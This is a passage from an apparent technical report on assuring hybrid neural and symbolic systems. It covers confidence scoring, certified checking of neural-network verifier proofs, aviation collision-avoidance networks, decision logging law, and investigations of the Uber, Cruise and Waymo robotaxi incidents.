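#### Proposals for a combined figure

Zheng and colleagues argue that developers should not combine proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations into a single confidence score. They want the safety case to record what each piece of evidence depends on and where it stops applying. Other papers take a more quantitative approach. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) starts from a safety target for the system and derives numerical requirements for its components. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) computes confidence values across the safety case and links them to the supporting evidence.

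Subjective logic, which the 2026 proposal on runtime confidence uses, at least separates bad evidence from missing evidence. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In a common version, *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it give

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

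Eight clean trials give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. After 998 clean trials, the uncertainty is 0.002. Four successes and four failures also give an uncertainty of 0.2, but belief and disbelief are then 0.4 each. The system can update these numbers while it operates, so confidence can change after approval.

However, nobody has shown that such figures correspond to actual safety. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA found that the methods they reviewed could produce implausible results and that proponents had mostly supported them with illustrative examples. An assessor has good reason to investigate when a score falls, but little reason to approve a car because its score is high.

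### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

The standard example of an inadequate safety case is the one for Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk. Those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

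Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on risk. Defenders of the approach add that reviewers are biased whatever form the evidence takes, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something definite to attack. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) builds such criticism into the method by requiring developers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they resolved each one. This is close to Leveson's own remedy, which is to try to show that the system is unsafe.

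The reply is persuasive only if somebody has a reason to look for defeaters. A developer facing a deadline has little reason to, so people with no stake in the launch date should fill in the right-hand column of the car's table. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites several attempts to generate defeaters with language models. This could produce a useful first list, but a long list of weak doubts can give a false impression of thoroughness.

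### What an independent auditor can check

An auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's account, but each kind of check needs a different kind of access.

| Check | What it can reveal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck proofs from certificates | A faulty verifier, or a proof for a different network | The network's weights, the formal requirement and the certificate |
| Run tests on withheld data | Poor performance outside the developer's own data | The ability to run the network and read its concepts; no weights or source code |
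| Inspect rule changes | New behaviour that nobody assessed | All versions of the rules, thresholds and concept definitions, with the reasons for each change |
| Probe the interface | Late, contradictory or misinterpreted concepts | A test bench that accepts inserted concepts and timestamps |

#### Proofs that somebody else can check

A report that a solver found no violation is only as trustworthy as the solver. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) points out that even solvers designed to give exact answers have programming bugs and rounding errors that attackers can exploit.

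Researchers have documented errors in neural network verifiers. Some arise because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In double precision, (1 + 10^16) − 10^16 gives 0, while 1 + (10^16 − 10^16) gives 1. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used such rounding effects to build a network with a hidden switch that a verifier failed to detect. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found altered images that fooled a network although a verifier had ruled out any such image. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), Zhou and colleagues trained networks with known violations hidden in them and used them to expose bugs in leading tools.

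According to Komendantskaya, proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible because it is a large, complex program. Instead, the verifier can output its proof as a certificate for a much smaller program to check. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program is supplied with evidence that it is safe to run.

A one-neuron network shows what a certificate contains. Its hidden value *h* equals the input *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise, and its output is 3 − 2*h*. The engineers claim that the output is never below 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1. A violation would require *h* > 1. The certificate splits the problem into two cases:

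- *x* is negative or zero, so *h* = 0, which contradicts *h* > 1;
- *x* is positive, so *h* = *x* ≤ 1, which also contradicts *h* > 1.

For a real network, the certificate is a tree of such cases. By the Farkas lemma, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces an obvious contradiction. The certificate stores the weights, so the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and compute the sums, without repeating the search.

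Isac and others built this for Marabou, the solver used in the crosswind proof. Their checker was a C++ program that had not itself been proved correct. Desmartin and others then wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover that uses exact arithmetic, and proved that it works. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and notes that tools such as Vehicle still need to incorporate something similar.

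An exact checker rejects a certificate that depends on the solver's rounding. It doesn't detect rounding in the car's own computer and can't establish whether the formula expresses the right requirement, so the auditor has to examine both separately.

#### Withheld data and changed rules

Withheld test data become weaker evidence each time they are reused. A network with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of processing 299 images without a mistake. If a developer submits 20 retrained versions that are no better, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or collect new images for each, and should give the developer as little detail about failures as is practical until the decision is final.

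When a rule changes, an auditor can use a solver to find every combination of concepts for which the old and new rules choose different actions. For the ambulance's added rule, they differ in only one of the eight combinations of `pedestrian`, `red_light` and `emergency`, which is a red light and an emergency with no pedestrian. The new risk is that the network wrongly reports that combination, so the auditor knows to ask for tests with a pedestrian in front of a red light, where the merged network fails.

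### When the network changes and the rules do not

Suppose the developers retrain the car's network on more images from dusk. The rules, concept definitions and thresholds stay the same.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the rules on all nine combinations | Survives |
| Proof that the code handles `unknown` and expired reports correctly | Survives |
| Finding that the car tolerates ten missed reports at 30 metres | Survives, because testers fed the rules directly |
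| Solver result and certificate for the network | Lapses |
| Concept tests on labelled images | Lapses, but testers can reuse images that the developers have not used |
| Distance error bound of 1.4 metres | Lapses until the engineers calibrate it again |
| Saliency maps and other explanations of the network | Lapses |
| Rate at which the monitor and network fail together | Lapses, because the new network may fail in different scenes |
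| Failure rate of the complete car | Lapses, but testers can rerun the scenarios |

Most of the evidence that can be reused with a new network concerns the symbolic half, which saves a lot of work if the rule set is large. It can be reused only if the new network meets the old interface contract. If recalibration gives a distance error of 1.8 metres, the network breaks the contract. The developers can improve the network, or accept 1.8 metres and raise the braking threshold from 17.0 to 17.4. If they raise the threshold, they also have to revise the proof of the fallback and check whether the earlier braking causes new problems.

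The contract must also limit consecutive misses. If the old network missed 2% of reports, always one at a time, and the new one misses 1% but in runs of twelve, the new network could cause a collision at 30 metres that the old one would have avoided.

Some changes to a network don't involve training. In the stop-sign example, the developers convert the network to a compact format that stores its weights less precisely, and AMLAS calls for rerunning the verification tests on the target hardware. Evidence can also lapse when nothing in the software changes. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a shift in driving conditions doesn't make the car unsafe at once but invalidates the measurements used to set a monitor's threshold. Paterson and colleagues report that when hospitals began using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, staff found hazards that the original analysis had missed,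 such as a correct diagnosis with an incomplete map of the affected tissue. The team had to return to the first stage of AMLAS.

### A collision-avoidance system under EASA's guidance

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have applied part of EASA's guidance to a system that combines neural networks with conventional software. The raw advice tables for ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, would take up hundreds of gigabytes, while one of the latest flight-management computers has 512 megabytes of memory. Neural networks take far less space, but they only approximate the tables, and a wrong answer could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft.

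Werner used a research version called PYCASX, with one network for climbing and descending and another for turning. The work followed EASA's 2024 concept paper in five steps: describe the users and intended operation, define the operating conditions, divide the system into functions, derive an operational design domain for each network, and choose its inputs and architecture. PYCASX is meant for use between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, in airspace without adverse weather where all aircraft broadcast their positions. Only the functions that choose the advice use networks.

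The design domain is derived concretely enough for an auditor to follow. The vertical network needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network considers the next 60 seconds, so the difference ranges from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The horizontal network's domain has 16 conditions, compared with six in an earlier description of a similar system. Those six did not include the type of aircraft, so helicopter data could have entered the training set unnoticed.

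The researchers themselves judged that the result fully met eight of 11 requirements and partly met the other three. Some gaps were unavoidable, because nobody can state how the data are distributed before collecting them. The requirements came from five EASA objectives. The researchers had selected two more at the start, both on architecture, but the assessment has no entries for them. Werner states that the framework can't by itself produce a complete assurance case.

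An auditor would also question the GPS error of zero and the pilot reaction time of zero in the domain tables. Taken literally, a reaction time of zero excludes every human pilot. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains about 667 feet in 20 seconds, but only 500 if the pilot takes five seconds to respond. Both figures ignore the time the aircraft needs to reach that rate. Earlier research made the same assumption, so the results are comparable, but that isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

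#### Correcting the network with a table

A separate study at the same centre, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), addresses whether the networks give the right advice. It combines each network with a lookup table of the network's known mistakes. The engineers run the network on every point of the original table and store the correct answer wherever the two disagree. In flight, the software uses a stored answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise. If a table had a million entries and the network got 97% right, the correction table would hold 30,000.

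In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of the data, and the combined system matched the original table on all of it. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. The centre had tried the idea two years earlier, in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (2024). The software was published with the new study, so an auditor can repeat the comparison point by point. Such a comparison is about as strong as evidence for a network gets, because it requires no sampling and no trust in a solver.

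However, it supports only a narrow claim, because the match holds at the grid points and a real aircraft will usually be between them. An earlier design by other researchers covered whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter.

A safety case that combined the two DLR studies would have a larger gap. The horizontal table assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), but Werner's domain for the horizontal network allows any speed from 0 to 600 knots. The exhaustive comparison therefore supports the claim only at 200 feet per second.

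Matching the table is also useful only if following the table's advice prevents collisions. Researchers had spent years proving properties of the early ACAS Xu networks in isolation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed a network together with the motion of the aircraft and found the system unsafe. A safety case for PYCASX would also need that kind of analysis, with realistic pilot behaviour and position errors.

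## Recording decisions and investigating an incident

If a car hits somebody, an investigator has to find out which claim in the developers' safety case was false, and relies heavily on the data the car stored. Suppose the one-rule car drives on at dusk and injures the pedestrian. If its decision record contains only `pedestrian = false`, the investigator can't even tell whether the network missed the person or detected them but other software lost the message.

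### What to store

A useful record lets the investigator recompute each step of the decision path separately. For the car at dusk, it would contain these items:

| Item | Example entry | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The camera image and the time the camera took it | Whether the pedestrian was visible at all |
| Concepts with scores | `pedestrian` 0.30, `red_light` 0.40, before the threshold | Whether the network missed the person or nearly reported one |
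| Memory of earlier images | No person tracked in the last two seconds | Whether the system lost somebody it had already detected |
| Rules applied | Stop rule: condition false. Default rule: go | Which rule produced the action |
| Rejected actions | "Slow down", rejected because no concept was `unknown` | Whether the planner had a safer option |
| Monitor states | Braking monitor on, not triggered, threshold 17.0 m | Whether the backup was working |
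| Commands and response | Speed held; wheel speeds | Whether the car did what the software ordered |
| Versions | Fingerprints of the weights, rules, thresholds, concept definitions and map | Which system made the decision |

Developers can easily overlook a system's memory of earlier images. If the system combines the current image with stored information about previous ones, the same image can lead to different decisions.

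Images take up most of the space. One camera recording ten uncompressed colour images a second, at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, produces about 224 gigabytes an hour. Thirty concept scores of four bytes each, recorded at the same rate, take up about 4 megabytes an hour. A car can therefore keep every score for months and overwrite its images after a few minutes, unless something triggers it to save them.

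That trigger must not depend on the network alone. A car that saves its images only when `pedestrian` is true at short range will save nothing when the network misses the pedestrian. A collision sensor works even when the network fails, but it does not detect near misses. Triggering on hard braking, a switch to the fallback controller, or a disagreement between the network and a separate LiDAR monitor would capture some of those.

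### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and supervise its operation. Providers and the organisations using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act lists specific log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems, so a hybrid medical device could arguably comply without storing any concept scores. Logging requirements for cars and aircraft come from those sectors' own rules.

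UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a data storage system for automated driving. The system records emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures, when the automation switches on or off, and when and why it prompts the driver to take over. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. A separate event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar values for a few seconds around a crash. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles adds requests to and from remote operators to the events that must be recorded.

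These records can show whether a person or the software was driving, which was the main purpose of the UN rule, but not why the software drove on. They contain no camera images, concepts or rules, and their timestamps have a resolution of one second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. No general law requires such a recorder, though Winfield and others later drafted an open standard for recorders in social robots. The proposal is much closer to the table above than the legal requirements are, but a developer of a hybrid system would still have to specify the scores, the rules and the rejected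 actions.

Reporting an incident is a separate duty from recording it, and the deadlines vary.

| Regime | Deadline for the manufacturer or provider | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not covered |
| EU medical-device law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious threat to public health | Covered if serious harm might have followed |
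| US medical devices | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public | Covered if a repeated malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| US automated vehicles (federal order as amended in 2025) | 5 days for the most serious crashes | Not covered |

For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for violations of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to medical-device law. It also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This matters for any product that receives over-the-air updates, because an overnight fix to the whole fleet could remove the version that caused the accident.

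### From timeline to fault

The investigator first builds a timeline. Cameras, brakes and planners may use different clocks, so the investigator aligns their logs using an event that appears in all of them, such as the jolt of the impact. At 50 kilometres an hour, an error of 0.3 seconds misplaces the car by 4.2 metres in the reconstruction, and it can make a brake command appear to come before the image that prompted it.

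Next, the investigator replays the decision one stage at a time, running the stored image through the network, the stored scores through the conversion to concepts, and the stored concepts through the rules. At each stage, the investigator compares the result with the log and with independent evidence of what was in the street. The first stage whose result conflicts with the independent evidence is the first wrong step. For the car at dusk, that step is the network's score of 0.30 for a pedestrian who was in plain view of a witness.

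The first wrong step isn't always the one to blame, so the investigator also tests counterfactuals. The car would have stopped if the score had been 0.50 or the threshold had been 0.30, and it would have slowed if a rule had handled `unknown`. Any of these changes might have prevented the accident, but the replay doesn't show which one the developers should have made, because that depends on what each component was supposed to do.

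| What the evidence shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The network reported a wrong concept in conditions where its contract promised a right one | Network |
| The network kept to its contract, but other code delayed, rounded off or lost its output | Interface |
| The rules received correct concepts and broke a written requirement | Rule |
| Every component met its written requirements | Specification |

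If the system had the interface contract described earlier, a score of 0.30 should have become `unknown`, and code that turned it into `false` was faulty. If there was no contract, nobody had decided what 0.30 should mean, and the specification was at fault. The log would be the same in both cases, so investigators need the requirements as well as the data. An accident will often have faults in more than one row.

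### Questioning the program with a solver

Trying one altered input at a time can miss the one that matters. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, let an investigator ask about whole ranges of inputs and get a proved answer. Their tool, soid, first uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with letters instead of numbers and follows both branches whenever a condition could go either way. For the one-rule car, with *p* and *r* as the scores for `pedestrian` and `red_light`, the result could be three paths:

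- *p* ≥ 0.5: stop
- *p* < 0.5 and *r* ≥ 0.5: stop
- *p* < 0.5 and *r* < 0.5: go

Joining the paths with "or" gives a formula Π that describes everything the program can do in the situations under study. The investigator writes the situation as a second formula, φ, and the behaviour as a third, β. The tool then handles three kinds of question. A factual question is about what the program did with the logged inputs. A "might" question is about whether at least one case in a range leads to the behaviour, so the solver looks for values that satisfy φ, Π and β together. A "would" question is about whether every case does, so the solver looks for values that satisfy φ and Π but not β.

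Suppose the investigator fixes *p* at 0.30 and asks whether the car would have gone for every other value of *r*. The solver returns "no" with a counterexample, such as *r* = 0.5, which the investigator can use to choose the next question.

Judson and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way entered a junction because another car was signalling a right turn, but that car went straight on. They used different rewards to train three versions of the decision model inside the same C program. The "standard" version was penalised heavily for crashing, the "impatient" one was rewarded only for speed, and the "pathological" one was rewarded mainly for crashes. All three drove into the junction, so an investigator could not identify the version from the accident alone.

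| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4 s |
| Might it have stayed still with another turn signal? | Yes | No | No | About 8 s |
| Might it have stayed still if the other car's position had also been different, within a range? | Yes | No | Yes | About 2 to 5 min |

The second question separates the standard car from the other two, and the third separates the impatient car from the pathological one. The distinction would matter in court, where causing a crash by misreading a signal is very different from trying to cause one. The slow answers came from letting the position take any value in a range, which raised the number of program paths from 3 to 19. Adding an irrelevant third car roughly doubled the time but added no paths.

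The tool analyses the complete program, so it can also find faults in the code around a correct model. In a second test, a decision tree estimated health risk from body mass index. The tree expected kilograms and metres, but the program received pounds and inches. Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has an index of about 36, but the faulty program calculates 0.05 and may report a low risk. The researchers asked whether any weight would lead to a high-risk result, and the solver found one in about four seconds. At that height, a person would have to weigh 147,000 pounds for the faulty program to calculate an index of 30, and an answer like that would lead an investigator to check the units.

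In a hybrid system, the method suits the rules and the code around them. Judson and colleagues leave deep networks to future work and assume that the program is deterministic and that the logs and code match what ran in the real car. An investigator could use the method to examine the rules, starting from the recorded concepts, and use a network verifier or edited images to examine the perception step.

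### When a replay gives another answer

A replay may fail to reproduce the decision even with the right software. Because of rounding, a graphics processor that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different sum. If the car stops when a score reaches 0.5, it would drive on at 0.4999999 on the road but stop at 0.5000001 in the laboratory. Messages can also arrive in a different order, a busy computer may have skipped an image, and a compressed image differs slightly from the one the network received. A missing random seed or tracking history can have larger effects.

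Storing the values passed between the stages keeps variation in the network from affecting the replay of the rules. Given the recorded concepts and internal state, the rules should produce exactly the recorded action. If they don't, the investigator probably has the wrong version or an incomplete log, and should stop until someone has explained the difference. The network's scores only need to match within a tolerance. If 100 replays give scores between 0.299 and 0.301, the original 0.30 is credible. If they range from 0.2 to 0.7, the investigator should report the variation as a finding, because the car's decision at that junction was partly a matter of chance.

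Counterfactual replays also become inaccurate once the altered car brakes, because the remaining images in the log show the view from a car that kept going. Judson and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only what the program would have decided, with its surroundings held fixed. To find out whether that decision would have prevented the crash, investigators need a simulation, which relies on assumptions about brakes, roads and how people move.

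### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decision path in unusual detail. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

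| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
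| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in good time, while the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour (71 km/h), but the way the software used its labels caused trouble. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no past movement, so it predicted that she would stand still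 or travel along her lane.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid violent braking for false alarms, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash within set limits. It couldn't, so it planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

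The published figures allow a rough check of which delay mattered most. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its build-up to 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Removing the one-second pause would have reduced the harm, but the car would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour under the same limits, or about 23 with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed. To stop completely within the original limits, the car had to begin braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. At that point the software had labelled her a bicycle moving along the next lane, so stopping in time required a better prediction.

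All four kinds of fault appear in this accident. The perception component never labelled her a pedestrian. At the interface, a new label erased the system's record of her movement. The braking rule delayed the response and was not designed to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. The specification did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although the software could sometimes predict such a crossing from the speed of someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian.

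The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. An investigation limited to the software would have missed the company's decision to rely on one person as the main protection in an emergency.

Volvo and Uber both supplied counterfactual simulations. Volvo, which had built the car, simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off during automated driving. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Uber reran the crash with its September 2018 software, which labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the path prediction, the tracking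 history and the emergency braking, so the result can't show which change was enough. Rerunning the crash with each change alone, and then in pairs, would have been more informative.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with the authorities and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings scattered through the reports into one sequence.

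| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi orders braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph and records a collision from the side |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
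| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the taxi into a degraded state, and it slows |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent gave the mistaken side collision as the root cause of the second movement. For a side collision, the software called for a stop in the outermost lane. For the collision that had really happened, it should have made an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the place as a suitable one. Written as a rule, the logic that Exponent describes is roughly:

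side_collision ∧ ¬in_outermost_lane ⇒ pull over.

The software treated both conditions as true when neither was, and correcting either error would apparently have kept the taxi where it was. Unstable labelling of the pedestrian, which was so important in Tempe, had no effect at this stage because the software responded in the same way to a collision with any object that was not a vehicle. The error that mattered was an inaccurate track of her position, because of which the software failed to detect that she was in front of the taxi and then beneath it.

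Koopman examines the specification as well as the two false facts. The taxi had recent evidence that it had probably hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, yet it moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. He argues that it should at least have needed permission from a remote operator, and that a safe design has to cope with map errors because they are inevitable. This finding is more useful because a rule against moving after an unexplained loss of a pedestrian covers more routes to the accident than the one removed by repairing the collision detector and the map.

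The two analyses differ more sharply about the first impact. Exponent wrote that the taxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own numbers, because the taxi was then about 23 metres from the point of impact and Exponent calculated that it could stop within 6.6 metres from a slightly higher speed, including the brake delay. Exponent also compared the taxi with a reasonable human driver, who would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the reports switch between standards of comparison. An investigator should state whether "avoidable" refers to what physics allowed, what this software could do or what a person would have done, because the answer depends on which is meant.

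The record of human involvement was also incomplete. The remote assistance centre in Arizona first received a three-second video that showed only the collision, and its staff connected to the taxi when it was already pulling over. Internal investigators reconstructed nearly everything else, but Fortune (2024) reports that they could not determine exactly what the remote team saw. A decision record should therefore include the images and messages that the system sent to its human supervisors, with the time each one reached them.

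### Waymo and the closed lanes

The most recent case has had no public reconstruction of this kind. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had passed ramp closure signs. Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) adds that Waymo paused its freeway service and prepared a software update.

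The problem returned, and in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. Waymo then issued two more recalls (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs the traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

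The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a summary of press reports, gives the most detail. The department said three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a fix. One press report said the cars already had an update for the other problem.

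None of these accounts explains how the software reached its decisions. The cars' perception may have failed to recognise the cones and signs. It may have recognised them but been overridden by an older map that showed the lane as open. Or the software may have identified the closure but had no rule for leaving the lane safely at freeway speed. Waymo's description of the fault, that a car may "enter and continue driving" in a closed lane, covers two decisions, which could have different causes. Continuing lasted longer than entering, so the logs of what each car detected while it drove between the cones would be especially useful.

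The recurrence after a recall suggests that the first update was incomplete or addressed a different cause, but outsiders can't tell which. The records required by law would help little because, without a crash, the cars' event data recorders may not have been triggered, and the federal order on crash reports does not apply.

### What medical reports leave out

Medicine has a large public collection of incident reports, the FDA's MAUDE database, but individual reports seldom contain enough information to trace a decision. Handley and others, in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), read 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. They judged that the AI might have contributed to the incident in 108 reports (about a quarter) and that another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide.

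In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Babic and others examined reports on about 950 AI devices and similarly found the existing system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. The reporting form suits a broken pump or a cracked implant. It asks for model, lot and serial numbers, but has no dedicated field for a network's score, the rule that used that score or the patients whose data the developers used to train the network.

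Even so, investigators can use the reports to find problems at the interface. *More Than Algorithms* (Lyell and others, 2023) classified 266 events and found that problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of them. Problems with how people used a device accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. Both kinds of problem can occur when the network works as intended. The percentages cover only events that people chose to report, so they can't be used to calculate failure rates.

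The least noticeable failures probably never reach the database. If the chest-scan software misses a `nodule`, its rule recommends nothing, and the doctor has no error message to report. Another hospital may find the cancer a year later. By then, a provider that kept its logs for only the AI Act's minimum of six months would have deleted the score. Manufacturers of such devices should keep their decision records for as long as the disease may take to appear.

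### Who holds the evidence

In both of the well-documented car accidents, investigators depended on the company whose product they were examining. Uber supplied the data and the software that played back what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB checked the car's speed and movements in Uber's data against Volvo's recorders, and they matched, but it had no second source for the labels and predicted paths.

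Cruise had even more control. The company gave police officers a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging, so that it could take the taxi back to its own premises instead of having it impounded. The complete 45-second video was available at 2:14 the next morning, but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the other data. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met the authorities that day, but nobody explained it in the first meetings. Cruise said it had meant the full video to show what happened without explanation. Poor internet connections interrupted several showings, and a forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later.

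The published investigation also has limits. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report does not describe. Other engineers cannot check how the software arrived at "side collision" because pages of Exponent's analysis are blacked out.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some data. Recordings show passers-by and injured people, and the software is valuable to competitors. An independent laboratory that examined the records under a duty of confidentiality would protect both interests better than redaction by the manufacturer does.

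Tampering is easier to guard against. The car can store each log entry with a digital fingerprint of the one before it and regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body. If someone later changes or removes an earlier entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This method can't show that an entry was accurate when the car wrote it or recover anything the car never stored, so a regulator or a standard still has to specify what the log must contain.

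Civil law is also starting to give manufacturers a reason to keep decision records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, but would find that difficult without a decision record.
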